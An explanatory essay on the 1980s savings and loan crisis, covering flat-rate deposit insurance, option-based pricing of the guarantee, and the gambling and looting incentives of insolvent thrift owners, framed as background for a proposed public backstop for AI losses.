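# Flat-Rate Deposit Insurance, the Savings and Loan Crisis, and What They Imply for a Public AI Loss Backstop

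## Thrifts, federal deposit insurance and the crisis in outline

Much of the American savings and loan industry collapsed during the 1980s, in what became known as the savings and loan crisis. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money out as mortgages. The federal government had insured those deposits since 1934, so it had to cover depositors' insured losses when thrifts failed. The cleanup lasted until 1995 and cost about $153 billion, most of which taxpayers paid. The crisis is relevant to any plan for government to cover extreme losses caused by artificial intelligence, because such a plan would again use public money to cover risks that private firms choose.

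### What a thrift did

The first thrift opened in Pennsylvania in 1831, when banks did not lend for homes. As Robinson recounts in *Savings and Loan Crisis*, members of early thrifts pooled their savings, lent the money to a few members to buy houses, and lent it again as those borrowers repaid it. By 1980, almost 4,000 thrifts held about $600 billion in assets, including about $480 billion in mortgages, or half of all home mortgage debt in the country.

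Thrifts typically made mortgages that ran for decades at a fixed interest rate and funded them with deposits that savers could in effect withdraw at once. Federal rules dating from the 1930s encouraged this pairing, partly through favorable tax treatment. Brewer and Mondschean note in *Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s* that it stayed profitable into the mid-1960s because market interest rates hardly moved. Thrifts earned the difference between the rate they charged borrowers and the slightly lower rate they paid savers.

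An invented thrift with $100 million in assets, in roughly the proportions of 1980, looks like this (real thrifts also borrowed a little, which the table leaves out):

| Assets | $ million | Liabilities and capital | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate mortgages | 80 | Deposits | 95 |
| Cash, securities and short loans | 20 | Capital | 5 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

Capital is assets minus liabilities. It is the owners' stake, and it absorbs losses first. If $3 million of the mortgages go bad, the thrift still owes its depositors $95 million and its capital drops to $2 million. If $8 million go bad, the thrift has $92 million in assets and owes $95 million, so it is insolvent. It can still run for years if nobody shuts it, because it only needs enough cash for the savers who withdraw on a given day, and on most days few do.

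### What deposit insurance is for

The same arithmetic explains bank runs. Suppose a rumor spreads that the thrift in the table has made bad loans. The thrift has enough cash to repay only some of its depositors, and it cannot quickly sell its mortgages at full price. Depositors who withdraw first get all their money back, and the rest bear the loss. Even a saver who thinks the rumor is false has good reason to withdraw, because other savers may believe it and their withdrawals can ruin a sound institution.

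Bank runs spread across the United States between 1930 and 1933. Christine Bradley, in a history of deposit insurance published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC (2000), counts 6,169 banks that suspended operations between the start of 1929 and Franklin Roosevelt's inauguration on March 4, 1933. By that day all 48 states had closed their banks or restricted withdrawals. Congress had turned down at least 149 proposals for deposit insurance over the previous 57 years, and Roosevelt himself opposed the idea, but the Banking Act of June 1933 included it. Deposit insurance discourages runs because savers who will get their money back whatever happens to the bank have no reason to rush to withdraw it. Coverage began at $2,500 per depositor and by 1980 had reached $100,000 per account.

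Congress set up separate systems for banks and thrifts. The FDIC, an independent agency, insured banks. Congress built the thrift system around the goal of home ownership, as the FDIC explains in *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. A 1932 law created twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks, which lent to thrifts, and put them under the Federal Home Loan Bank Board (the Bank Board). A 1933 law let the Bank Board charter and regulate federal thrifts. In 1934 Congress created the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) to insure thrift deposits and placed it under the Bank Board too. The Bank Board was therefore responsible for issuing federal charters, promoting the industry's growth, regulating it and insuring its deposits. All thrifts paid the FSLIC the same percentage of their deposits as a premium, regardless of their risk.

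A few states ran their own deposit insurance funds, which offered weaker protection than federal insurance, and in 1985 depositors in two of these states lost full access to their money. In March, according to the chronology in the FDIC's *The S&L Crisis*, Ohio's governor closed the state's thrifts because the expected failure of one of them, Home State Savings Bank, threatened to drain the state fund. In May, depositors in Maryland queued outside a troubled institution in Baltimore after a court had limited withdrawals. Federally insured thrifts were in no better shape as a group, but the federal guarantee maintained depositors' confidence, as Congress had designed it to do. Hundreds of these thrifts were insolvent, yet more than $120 billion of net new money had come into the industry during 1983 and 1984.

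Deposit insurance also removed a check on risk-taking. Uninsured depositors restrain a bank that takes chances by asking for more interest or withdrawing their money, but insured depositors have little reason to monitor the risks their bank takes. Suppose the owners of the thrift in the table put $20 million into a venture that fails completely. They lose their $5 million of capital, and the insurer has to cover the other $15 million. If the venture had succeeded, the owners would have kept the profit. This tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss is called moral hazard. Private insurers limit it by charging risky customers more and by keeping the right to cancel, as Brewer and Mondschean point out.

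The example simplifies the thrifts of 1980, because only a fifth of the federally insured ones had shareholders. The rest were mutual associations, which belonged to their members, and nobody could get rich by owning one. But by 1986, thrifts with shareholders held 64 percent of the industry's assets.

### The first phase: interest rates, 1979 to 1982

Thrifts got into trouble before most of them had taken any unusual risk. The danger was in the ordinary balance sheet.

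Take one mortgage of $100,000 at 8 percent, which brings in $8,000 of interest a year. Now let the market rate rise to 10 percent. An investor can get $8,000 a year by lending out $80,000 at the new rate, so nobody will pay much more than $80,000 for the old loan. The FDIC uses the same figures in its own illustration, and adds the point that matters most here: the borrower still owes the whole $100,000 and is expected to repay it. No one has defaulted. (The sum ignores the gradual repayment of principal, which makes the fall in value smaller. On the other hand, rates went far above 10 percent.)

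At that discount, the $80 million of mortgages held by the thrift in the table would sell for $64 million. With its other $20 million, the thrift would have assets of $84 million. Its deposits do not shrink, because a saver with $1,000 in an account is owed $1,000 at any interest rate, so its capital falls from $5 million to minus $11 million. The thrift is insolvent at market value, but its books still show $5 million of capital because they carry each loan at the amount still owed.

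This loss matters even though every borrower pays in full, because the thrift has to pay its savers in the meantime. When deposits cost 7 percent, it pays out $6.65 million a year and takes in $7.8 million: $6.4 million from the mortgages and $1.4 million from the short-term assets, if those also earn 7 percent. When deposits cost 11 percent, it pays out $10.45 million. The short-term assets now earn more, but the mortgages still bring in $6.4 million, so total income is only $8.6 million. The thrift loses $1.85 million a year before paying wages, and its capital is gone in less than three years. The market-value figure shows losses that will appear in the books later, unless rates fall first.

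Those two deposit costs are actual industry averages. *Thrift Industry Crisis* (Brumbaugh and Carron, 1987) reports that thrifts' average cost of funds was 7 percent in 1978 and more than 11 percent in 1982. Inflation had been pushing interest rates up through the 1970s, and in October 1979 the Federal Reserve began to restrict the growth of the money supply and let rates move freely. Short-term rates rose from 9.06 percent in June 1979 to 15.2 percent in March 1980, according to Econlib's *Savings and Loan Crisis*. The rate on new thirty-year mortgages peaked at over 18 percent.

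Thrifts had few ways to avoid losses. Federal ceilings limited the interest they could pay on most accounts, so savers moved to money market funds, which invested in short-term securities and by 1981 paid about five percentage points more than thrifts did. Over six quarters in 1981 and 1982, withdrawals exceeded new deposits by more than $34 billion. Regulators had begun loosening the ceilings in 1978 to slow the outflow, but a thrift that kept its deposits by paying market rates took the losses just described. Mortgages whose rate moved with the market would have protected the thrifts, but before 1979 hardly any thrifts outside California were allowed to make them.

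The FDIC counts 118 thrift failures from 1980 to 1982, involving $43 billion in assets. The previous 45 years had 143 failures, involving $4.5 billion. Brumbaugh and Carron count 368 failures for the same three years, mainly because they include weak thrifts that the Bank Board pushed into mergers, which the FDIC lists separately. On either count, most of the damage was in thrifts that stayed open. Tangible capital, which excludes goodwill and other assets that nobody could sell, fell from 5.3 percent of the industry's assets in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982. At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent by this measure.

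Whether the thrift industry looked insolvent in 1982 depended on the measure. Brumbaugh and Carron put its capital at 3.69 percent of assets under the regulators' accounting rules, 0.54 percent in tangible terms, and minus 12.03 percent by estimated market value. The last figure is close to the invented thrift's minus $11 million on $100 million. The Bank Board used the first measure, the most generous of the three.

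The market-value estimates are uncertain. In *The Failure and Survival of Thrifts*, Benston, Carhill and Olasov (1991) cite estimates of a $17.5 billion shortfall at the end of 1980, $44.1 billion by mid-1981 and perhaps $109 billion at the end of 1982, when about two-thirds of thrifts were insolvent at market value. They also warn that these figures may be too high. Mortgage rates in 1981 and 1982 included a charge for the borrower's right to refinance if rates fell, as many people expected, so discounting old loans at those rates understates their value. Even half the 1982 estimate would have been several times the $6.3 billion that the FSLIC had in reserve.

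### The second phase: bad loans, 1983 to 1989

Money market rates dropped from over 16 percent to below 9 percent in 1983. The cost of deposits fell back below the return on assets, and the industry reported a profit of $1.9 billion that year after losing more than $4 billion in each of the previous two. If the crisis had ended there, it would have been an interest-rate problem that cost the FSLIC a few billion dollars.

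At the end of 1983, 515 thrifts were still insolvent by tangible capital. The FSLIC could not afford to close them, and its parent agency let them carry on under relaxed capital and accounting rules. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982, and looser rules in several states, allowed thrifts to lend for much more than houses. Thrifts' total assets grew by 56 percent in three years. Mortgage loans fell from 78 percent of assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986, and some of the new money was lent to developers to buy land and build on it. The FDIC thinks that high-risk development loans, and the mortgages on the same properties, were most likely the main cause of thrift failures after 1982.

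A loan of this kind fails differently from an old mortgage at 8 percent. The mortgage loses market value when rates rise but regains it when they fall, and a lender that can hold it is eventually repaid in full. Lower rates don't restore the value of a loan on an office block that nobody wants to rent. In Texas, where oil prices collapsed and office vacancy rates passed 30 percent, the FSLIC decided in 1987 that burning some unfinished condominiums financed by a bankrupt thrift was cheaper than trying to sell them. By then the GAO, the audit office of Congress, was attributing the industry's decline largely to poor assets and no longer to the narrow interest spreads of the early 1980s.

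For several years industry totals hid this because most thrifts were doing well. In the last quarter of 1986, 74 percent of thrifts made a combined $2.3 billion, while the rest lost $3.2 billion. From 1987 the industry as a whole lost money, with losses of $7.8 billion in 1987, $13.4 billion in 1988 and $17.6 billion in 1989, far more than in any year of the first phase. The worst year for failures was 1988, when 190 thrifts with $98 billion in assets failed, more than 40 percent of them in Texas.

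The FSLIC was insolvent by the end of 1986. In January 1987 the GAO announced a deficit of at least $3.8 billion, and the FDIC's later tables show a year-end deficit of $6.3 billion. Congress did not fund a real cleanup until 1989.

### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | The Federal Reserve restricts money growth, and interest rates soar. |
| March 31, 1980 | The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act starts to phase out ceilings on deposit interest, raises insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and widens thrifts' lending powers. |
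| October 15, 1982 | The Garn–St Germain Depository Institutions Act widens those powers further and loosens capital requirements. |
| December 31, 1986 | The FSLIC is insolvent. |
| August 1987 | The Competitive Equality Banking Act lets the FSLIC raise up to $10.8 billion, which proves far too little. |
| August 9, 1989 | The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act abolishes the FSLIC and the Bank Board, hands thrift insurance to the FDIC and creates the Resolution Trust Corporation to close or sell failed thrifts. |
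| 1991 | The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act rewrites the rules under which the FDIC operates. |
| December 31, 1995 | The Resolution Trust Corporation shuts down, having dealt with 747 thrifts. |

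## What a flat premium gives away

### What thrifts paid

In 1984 the invented thrift with $95 million of deposits would have paid the FSLIC about $79,000 for a year's insurance, whether it held only Treasury bills or had lent heavily to condominium developers in Texas.

The rate was one-twelfth of 1 percent of deposits, or 8.3 cents per $100. Miles and Jackson (2005) list the premiums by year in *Bank and Thrift Deposit Insurance Premiums*. The FSLIC charged 25 cents in 1934, 12.5 cents from 1935 to 1949, and 8.3 cents from 1950 to 1984. In 1985, as failures mounted, it used a power it had held for fifty years to levy the largest special assessment the law allowed. This added 12.5 cents, bringing the total to 20.8 cents, where it stayed through 1989. Neither the FSLIC nor the FDIC could raise its regular premium until Congress changed the law that year.

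The 1935 banking law set banks' premium at one-twelfth of 1 percent of deposits too, according to the FDIC, but from 1950 banks got part of the money back whenever losses were low. In 1979 they paid 3.3 cents per $100 of deposits after rebates, while thrifts paid the full 8.3 cents. Within each industry, every institution paid the same rate.

Congress had heard the case against a flat premium. In 1933 bankers who opposed deposit insurance complained that it was not really insurance, because a sound bank and a reckless one would pay the same rate. Flood (1992) recounts in *The Great Deposit Insurance Debate* that a banker named Guy Emerson thought banks could be sorted into risk classes by location, size and lending policy. The American Bankers Association thought this was hopeless and called the risks "wholly unpredictable." Nobody seems to have seriously tried to write risk-based premiums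 into the bill. The law then required the FDIC to charge a uniform rate, and Garnett, Henry and colleagues (2020) point out in *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* that it had no authority to charge banks different rates for almost sixty years.

Flat premiums were also easy to run, which is the reason the St. Louis Fed's *Deposit Insurance Reform* gives for using them. Charging banks according to risk is hard for two reasons set out in the Treasury Department's *Modernizing the Financial System* (1991). Banks make money by knowing things about borrowers that outsiders don't, so the insurer nearly always knows less than the bank. Bank failures also cluster around recessions and other shocks. A car insurer finds out within a year or two whether it is charging young drivers enough, but a deposit insurer might wait decades. In 1983 the FDIC still called a system that tied premiums closely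 to risk "simply not feasible." David Pyle, a Berkeley finance professor who discussed that verdict in 1984, was less sure, because private lenders price the risk of corporate borrowers every day.

The Treasury Department distinguished two ways a premium can be wrong. It can be too low or too high overall, which subsidizes or taxes the whole industry. Or it can be right on average but fail to rise when an institution takes more risk. An insurer with the second problem can stay solvent for years while cautious institutions subsidize riskier ones.

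### The guarantee as an option

Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed how to calculate what the guarantee is worth to a particular thrift. He noticed that deposit insurance works like a put option, a contract that gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price on a set date, whatever it is worth by then.

Suppose that in a year examiners value the assets of the thrift with $95 million of deposits. Ignoring interest, if the assets are worth $110 million, the owners can pay every depositor and keep $15 million, and the guarantee costs the insurer nothing. If the assets are worth $88 million, the owners walk away, and the insurer takes over the assets and pays depositors $95 million, losing $7 million. In effect, the owners have the right to sell the assets to the insurer for the amount of the deposits, and they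 will use it only when the assets are worth less than that.

Traders already had a formula for pricing put options, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published in 1973. Merton's version, per dollar of deposits, is:

g = N(h₂) − (1/d) × N(h₁)

where h₁ = (ln d − t/2) / √t and h₂ = h₁ + √t.

- g is the value of the guarantee per dollar of deposits, and therefore the fair premium.
- d is deposits divided by the market value of assets. Below 1 the thrift is solvent at market value, and above 1 it is insolvent.
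- t is the variance of the return on assets over the period until the audit. It equals the yearly volatility squared, times the number of years, so 3 percent volatility for one year gives t = 0.0009.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) comes out below x.

In the first term, N(h₂) is the probability that the assets will fall short of the deposits at the audit, calculated as if the assets earned only the riskless rate on average, as is usual in option pricing. If they fall short, the insurer pays the deposits in full. The second term is the value of the assets it collects in return. The interest rate drops out because deposits grow at the same riskless rate the formula uses for discounting.

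For a thrift with d = 0.95 and volatility of 3 percent, ln d is −0.0513, which makes h₁ = −1.725 and h₂ = −1.695. The normal table gives N(h₁) = 0.04228 and N(h₂) = 0.04506. So g = 0.04506 − 0.04228/0.95 = 0.00055, or 5.5 cents per $100 of deposits. The chance of a shortfall is about 4.5 percent, and most possible shortfalls are small.

### Four thrifts at one price

The table repeats the calculation for four thrifts over one year and compares the results with the two flat charges of the 1980s. All amounts are per $100 of deposits.

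| Deposits / assets | Volatility | Fair premium | At the 8.3-cent rate | At the 20.8-cent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3% | $0.055 | overpays $0.03 | overpays $0.15 |
| 0.95 | 10% | $1.99 | underpays $1.90 | underpays $1.78 |
| 1.05 | 3% | $4.83 | underpays $4.74 | underpays $4.62 |
| 1.05 | 10% | $6.73 | underpays $6.64 | underpays $6.52 |

The first thrift pays 2.8 cents more than its insurance is worth, and the second pays $1.90 less, so it takes the overpayments of about 67 thrifts like the first to cover the underpayment of one like the second. At the 1985 rate, it takes 12. If there aren't enough thrifts like the first, the insurance fund shrinks, and once it is empty, taxpayers cover the shortfall.

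The first two thrifts have the same capital and differ only in their assets. An owner who switches from the first thrift's assets to the second's raises the value of the guarantee by $1.93 per $100 of deposits, or about $1.8 million on $95 million, with no change in the premium. A higher flat premium would not have removed this gain, because the owner would pay the same amount before and after the switch. The special assessment of 1985 brought the FSLIC more money, but it charged the safe thrift nearly four times what its guarantee was worth.

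For a thrift with 5 percent capital, the flat premium of 8.3 cents is fair when asset volatility is about 3.3 percent, and too low when volatility is higher. Pyle put the volatility of long-term Treasury bonds at 5 to 6 percent a year and that of common stocks at 20 to 30 percent. At 5 percent volatility, the fair premium is 41 cents, about five times the flat rate. A thrift could therefore draw a large subsidy by holding long-term Treasury bonds, without taking any default risk.

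Capital works like the deductible in a car insurance policy, a comparison Whalen (1997) makes in *The Competitive Implications of Safety Net-Related Subsidies*. If the second thrift had 10 percent capital instead of 5, its fair premium would drop from $1.99 to 79 cents. An insurer that must charge a flat price can still protect itself by requiring more capital from riskier institutions. McCulloch made this point in 1978 and saw no essential difference between charging a fair premium for the capital a bank has and requiring enough capital to make the existing premium fair.

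For the two insolvent thrifts, most of the "premium" is a loss that has already happened. Each has $1.05 of deposits for every dollar of assets, so closing it today would cost the insurer $4.76 per $100 of deposits. Waiting a year adds about 6 cents to the expected cost if the assets are stable and $1.97 if they are volatile. Delay alone therefore costs little, but it becomes expensive when the owners can also choose risky assets, and insolvent owners have the strongest reasons to choose them.

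### What share prices implied about banks

The formula requires the market value and volatility of a bank's assets, but most of those assets are loans that nobody trades. *Pricing Risk-Adjusted Deposit Insurance* (Ronn and Verma, 1986) estimates both figures from share prices. A bank's shares are a kind of option, since shareholders receive whatever is left after the depositors are paid and never less than zero. The value and volatility of the assets can therefore be inferred from those of the shares. This method could not be applied to most thrifts, which were mutual associations and had no shares, so nearly all the estimates are for large banks.

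Whalen surveyed this literature, including the paper by Ronn and Verma and an earlier one by Marcus and Shaked (1984). He worked for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, and was responding to the claim that cheap insurance gave banks an unfair advantage in other lines of business. He reports that most researchers found the guarantee was worth less than the premium for most banks in their samples, but far more for a few, usually weak ones.

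The figures he quotes from Kuester and O'Brien (1990) show how unevenly fair premiums were distributed across banks. The sample covered 230 large banks, which at the time paid 8.3 cents per $100. The average fair premium was about 0.4 cents in December 1986 and 2.3 cents a year later, when the median was 0.07 cents. On every date examined, roughly 85 percent of the banks were below the average. The October 1987 stock market crash probably pushed up the later estimates, and the sample included the large Texas banks that failed in 1988 and 1989.

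Taken at face value, even the average bank was paying too much. Whalen goes further and counts the cost of complying with regulation as part of the price of insurance. He puts that cost very roughly at 26 cents per $100 of deposits in 1987. The Treasury Department also describes supervision as an implicit premium, but says it restrains risk only to the extent that it costs risky institutions more than safe ones.

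There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. First, they are unstable, as Whalen stresses. The correlation between a bank's estimate at the end of 1986 and its estimate a year later was only 0.32, so a premium based on one year's share prices would have been a poor guide to the next year's premium. Second, they depend on an assumption about when the authorities close a failing bank. Kuester and O'Brien assumed closure as soon as assets equalled liabilities, while Ronn and Verma allowed assets to fall to 97 percent of liabilities. Others have argued that in the 1980s closure typically came at about 90 percent.

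Whalen estimated fair premiums for the 50 largest domestic bank holding companies at several closure points, using data for June 1996, when they were well capitalized. The average premium was 1 cent per $100 with closure at 95 percent, and 30 cents for the same banks with closure at 90 percent, although the median at 90 percent was only 4 cents. So the low estimates for the 1980s show that insurance was cheap for most large banks if regulators closed failing ones on time, which was in doubt.

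### What the formula leaves out

Timely closure is part of the basic model. Ritchken, Thomson and Popova (1995), in *The Changing Role of Banks and the Changing Value of Deposit Guarantees*, state the usual rule that the insurer shuts a bank immediately if its assets are worth less than its deposits on the audit date. The value of the guarantee depends crucially on the closure point, according to the abstract of *Pricing deposit insurance in the UK* (1995), a Bank of England study of eight large British banks.

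Pyle measured how much it matters. He treated the guarantee as permanent, with an audit about once a year on average, and assumed regulators would close a bank when its ratio of assets to deposits fell to a chosen level. His example of how the true ratio at closure can be lower than the chosen one is close to what happened to thrifts. In the example, regulators close any institution whose book assets fall below 103 percent of deposits. If the assets are worth 15 percent less than their book value, the real closure point is about 87.5 percent, and the insurer gets assets worth about 87.5 cents for each dollar it pays depositors.

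Pyle then found that a 1 percent slip in the closure point raised the insurer's liability by 7 to 20 times as much as a 1 percent rise in asset volatility. For changes of around 20 percent, the ratio was smaller, in some cases less than two to one. He concluded that closing institutions on time should be a higher priority for reform than pricing their risk. That seems right, but comparing equal percentages somewhat overstates the importance of the closure point, because volatility can change by much more. The closure point slipped by an eighth in his example, while a thrift that sells bonds and buys land can triple its volatility.

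The formula also assumes that the audit date is fixed in advance. Merton dropped that assumption in 1978 and let audits occur at random. A harder problem is that the formula assumes a single volatility for the whole period, but the owners can change the thrift's assets, and so their volatility, after the examiners leave.

Another assumption is that asset values move smoothly, without jumps. McCulloch (1978), in *Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries*, objected that the prices of bonds and most other assets have fatter tails than the bell curve, meaning that very large changes happen much more often than it predicts. He replaced it with a family of distributions that allows for jumps. If prices moved smoothly, an examiner watching a bank every minute could shut it the moment its capital hit zero, and the insurer would never lose anything.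 But a jump can take a bank's assets from adequate to far less than it owes before anyone can act. McCulloch thought the bell curve would greatly understate the fair premium.

At least one correction goes the other way. A lender can never get back more than the loan and its interest, but the basic model puts no limit on how far assets can rise. Ritchken and colleagues argue that the model therefore exaggerates what owners gain from risk. Their argument fits a thrift that only made loans better than one that owned property or took a share in a developer's profits.

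### The fifty quiet years

Thrift premiums were flat from 1934, yet hardly anything went wrong for 45 years. If underpriced risk is so tempting, why did thrift owners wait until the 1980s to take it? Pyle says someone had recently asked him why anyone should worry about a system that had stayed solvent through fifty difficult years.

His first answer was that it might not be solvent. He cited an estimate by the economist Edward Kane that insured thrifts and mutual savings banks together had a net worth of minus $100 billion to minus $175 billion in December 1981. McCulloch had explained three years earlier how such a shortfall could arise without warning. Fires and embezzlements are spread fairly evenly over time, so an insurer can set this year's premiums against this year's claims. Interest-rate losses hit every thrift at the same time, perhaps once in 10 years or once in 100. An insurer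 should therefore expect a long run of quiet years before such a loss, whether or not it has charged enough.

His data also suggest that the flat rate may not have been far off for an old-fashioned thrift. He used Treasury bond prices to estimate how much the value of a 20-year loan repaid in monthly installments would have moved between 1951 and 1977. In about half of the months, the unexpected change was no more than 0.65 percent. If the changes had been normally distributed, that would imply a volatility of about 3.2 percent a year. With that volatility and 5 percent capital, Merton's formula gives a fair premium of 7.6 cents, just under the 8.3 cents that thrifts were paying. The match is partly luck, and the fat tails McCulloch found would raise the fair premium, as would any allowance for defaults. Still, the flat rate looks like a tolerable price for an old-fashioned thrift, and it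 became a bad one when interest rates turned volatile and thrifts moved into other assets.

Flood explains this differently, arguing that Congress never relied on the premium to control risk. The 1933 act capped coverage, limited the interest banks could pay, raised the minimum capital for new national banks, restricted banks' dealings in securities, and let regulators remove a bank's managers. Those rules applied to banks, but thrifts also faced tight limits on their activities until the laws of 1980 and 1982. Earlier experiments lend this explanation some support. Eight states set up guarantee funds for bank deposits between 1908 and 1917, and all of them failed. Supporters of the federal plan blamed farming states' dependence on a single crop, and even the bankers conceded that a national fund would spread its risks better. The state failures therefore do not settle how much flat pricing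 was to blame.

The best-known reply is that owners want to protect their charter value, the future profit they lose if the authorities close their institution. When competition is weak, a charter is worth a lot, and a sensible owner will not risk it on a volatile portfolio, however cheap the insurance is.

The four-thrift table shows how valuable a charter must be to deter its owner from taking more risk. For the thrift with $95 million of deposits, raising volatility from 3 to 10 percent adds $1.8 million to the value of the guarantee, but it also raises the chance of insolvency at the next audit from 4.5 to 32 percent. If insolvency means losing the charter, the owner gains from the extra risk only when the charter is worth less than about $6.6 million. An owner with a $10 million charter would therefore keep volatility at 3 percent. With the same premium and capital but a $3 million charter,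 the owner would have good reason to raise it to 10 percent.

Charters probably did lose value. Ceilings on deposit interest and barriers against out-of-state rivals had protected banks and thrifts for decades, but both were weakening by the early 1980s. Pyle noticed that this hurt the insurers in two ways, because owners had less reason to be cautious and failed institutions would sell for less. Out-of-state buyers had been paying extra for failed thrifts to get into new markets, and had made more than a dozen such acquisitions in about two years. Once anyone could enter those markets freely, buyers would have no reason to pay the insurer extra for access.

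Michael Keeley tested the idea in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), using data on large bank holding companies from the 1970s and the first half of the 1980s. He measured charter value as the ratio of the market value of a company's assets, inferred from its share price, to their book value. Companies with higher charter value had more capital, at market value, per dollar of assets, and they paid lower interest on large certificates of deposit, which insurance did not fully cover. The interest rate finding is more convincing, because a high share price almost automatically raises both the charter measure and the capital ratio, while the interest rate reflects what lenders with money at risk demanded. Keeley concluded that growing competition had eroded charter values and that banks had responded by taking more risk.

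This is good evidence that flat premiums do less harm when owners have something to lose. It is less clear how far it explains what happened to the thrifts. Keeley studied large banks with traded shares, and in 1980 most thrifts had no shareholders to lose from a fall in charter value. Thrifts had also filled their books with the long fixed-rate mortgages that caused the losses of the first phase while their charters were still valuable. The fall in charter value looks at least as much like a result of those losses as a cause. And in late 1986, when every thrift faced the same premium and the same new competition, most were still making money.

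## Why an insolvent thrift gambles, and the evidence that thrifts did

Once their capital is gone, a thrift's owners can gain even from a bet that loses money on average.

### A bet that pays only with someone else's money

A thrift owes its depositors 100 and holds assets worth 95. Its owners can leave the assets alone or put some of them into a venture with a 20 percent chance of gaining 35 and an 80 percent chance of losing 25. The venture loses 13 on average (0.2 × 35 − 0.8 × 25 = −13), so nobody should invest their own money in it.

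| | Assets afterwards | Owners get | Insurer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Bet wins (20%) | 130 | 30 | 0 |
| Bet loses (80%) | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Bet, on average | 82 | 6 | 24 |

The bet raises the owners' expected payoff from 0 to 6 and the insurer's expected loss from 5 to 24. Of the additional 19 that the insurer expects to lose, 6 goes to the owners and 13 is wasted on the venture. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, because only a large win can make the thrift solvent again.

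The owners of a thrift with the same deposits but assets of 110 would refuse the bet, because they already have 10 for certain. If they won, they would have 45. If they lost, the thrift would be 15 short and they would have nothing, so the bet is worth only 9 to them.

Owners start to prefer this bet once capital falls below 8.75, so even a solvent thrift may gamble. At assets of 105, the bet is worth 8 to the owners, compared with a sure 5 if they decline it. These owners would lose the charter four times out of five if they took the bet, so a charter worth more than 3.75 would deter them. At assets of 80 the bet is still worth 3, but at 65 even a win would only bring the thrift level with its debts, and the owners would have to find a bet with longer odds and a larger prize.

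The bet depends on the owners having limited liability, depositors leaving their money in the thrift, and the regulator letting it stay open. Without limited liability, the owners would have to cover any shortfall themselves. They would lose 5 by doing nothing and 18 on average by betting, so they would not bet.

Uninsured depositors who knew about the venture would withdraw their money. They would expect to get back 100 if it won and 70 if it lost, or 76 on average. To break even, they would need 220 after a win, but the thrift would then have only 130, so no interest rate could compensate them.

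If the regulator closes the thrift today, the insurer loses 5 and the owners never place the bet. Brewer and Mondschean say that underpriced insurance need not lead to excessive risk if regulators step in early, make owners put in new capital, or sell or liquidate a thrift as soon as it becomes insolvent.

A risk-based premium would not have stopped this bet. The insurer would need to charge 24 to cover it, but the thrift has no capital to pay with, and any payment would come out of assets that the insurer will probably inherit. Risk-based pricing can discourage owners who still have capital to lose, but once that capital is gone, the insurer has to close the thrift or control what it does.

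### Taking the money out instead

Some owners may not have cared whether their bets won. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, argued that gambling could not explain the behavior of many failed thrifts. Gamblers check borrowers and watch expenses because every dollar lost reduces their winnings. Many thrifts, however, kept no reasonable records of their loans, did not verify what borrowers told them, and in some cases lent without loan applications.

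In Akerlof and Romer's model, nothing is uncertain. Let V be what the thrift is really worth and M the most its owners can pay themselves. If M is less than V, the owners do best by running the thrift well. If M is greater, they borrow from insured depositors, pay themselves M and let the thrift default. Akerlof and Romer call this looting, or bankruptcy for profit.

The owners of the thrift that owes 100 and holds 95 could also loot it. They put money into a project that is certain to lose 25 but shows a profit of 8 in its first year. They then take in 8 of new deposits and pay themselves a dividend of 8. The thrift now owes 108 and holds 70, so the insurer loses 38. The owners prefer looting to the bet because it gives them 8 for certain, while the bet has an expected payoff of 6. Even the owners of the thrift with assets of 110, who refused the bet, would loot it if they could take out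 12, since their stake is worth only 10.

The owners gained 8 and the insurer lost an extra 33. Looters destroy far more value than they take because once they have decided to default, they have no reason to care what the assets will be worth later.

A thrift can report a profit on a doomed project by lending the developer enough to cover the first few years' interest as well as the building. The developer pays the interest out of the loan, and the thrift records its own money as income. Akerlof and Romer show that looting is profitable for the owners once the gap between the reported return on assets and the cost of deposits exceeds the capital requirement. If the requirement is 3 percent of assets and the gap is 5 percentage points, the owners can take out more than their whole stake in a year while the books still show enough capital.

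Large dividends attract attention, so Akerlof and Romer think most looting went through side deals. In 1988 the Southmark Corporation traded a group of companies to its own thrift, San Jacinto Savings of Houston, for real estate. Regulators approved the swap because an investment bank had valued the companies at $140.6 million. By 1990 it was clear that the companies were worth less than nothing.

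Many such deals were illegal, so a fuller version of the model subtracts the expected cost of lawsuits and prosecution from what the owners can take. If enforcement is strong enough, the owners are better off running the thrift honestly.

### Telling a looter from a gambler

A bad loan looks much the same whether the lender was gambling or stealing. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to know whether the loan could ever have paid off, how carefully the thrift had checked it, and how much money the owners had taken out by the time the thrift failed.

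Akerlof and Romer's main evidence is loans that they think could never have paid off. At Empire Savings and Loan in Mesquite, Texas, thrift owners and developers sold similar parcels back and forth at rising prices, and a friendly appraiser used those prices as evidence of value. Regulations limited how much Empire could lend to one borrower, so it eventually paid finder's fees to people who brought in new "developers." FCA, a California thrift that grew to $34 billion in assets, reportedly lent to any developer willing to pay 20 percent interest plus fees, a policy known in the industry for attracting projects headed for default.

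Two economists who commented on the paper when it came out were only partly convinced. Robert Hall objected that it showed how thrifts invented income but gave much less evidence that owners had taken money out. Its account of Empire, for example, left out what the owners received. He thought the same facts could also describe managers who "got caught up in a frenzy of bad lending" and gained little from it.

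Gregory Mankiw doubted that anyone could tell a hopeless loan from a very risky one after the fact. The price of oil halved in 1986, and he argued that if it had doubled instead, the owners of the Texas thrifts might have looked like farsighted investors. He also thought that the same owner could easily both gamble with a thrift and loot it, since an owner who is gambling has good reason to loot in case the gamble fails.

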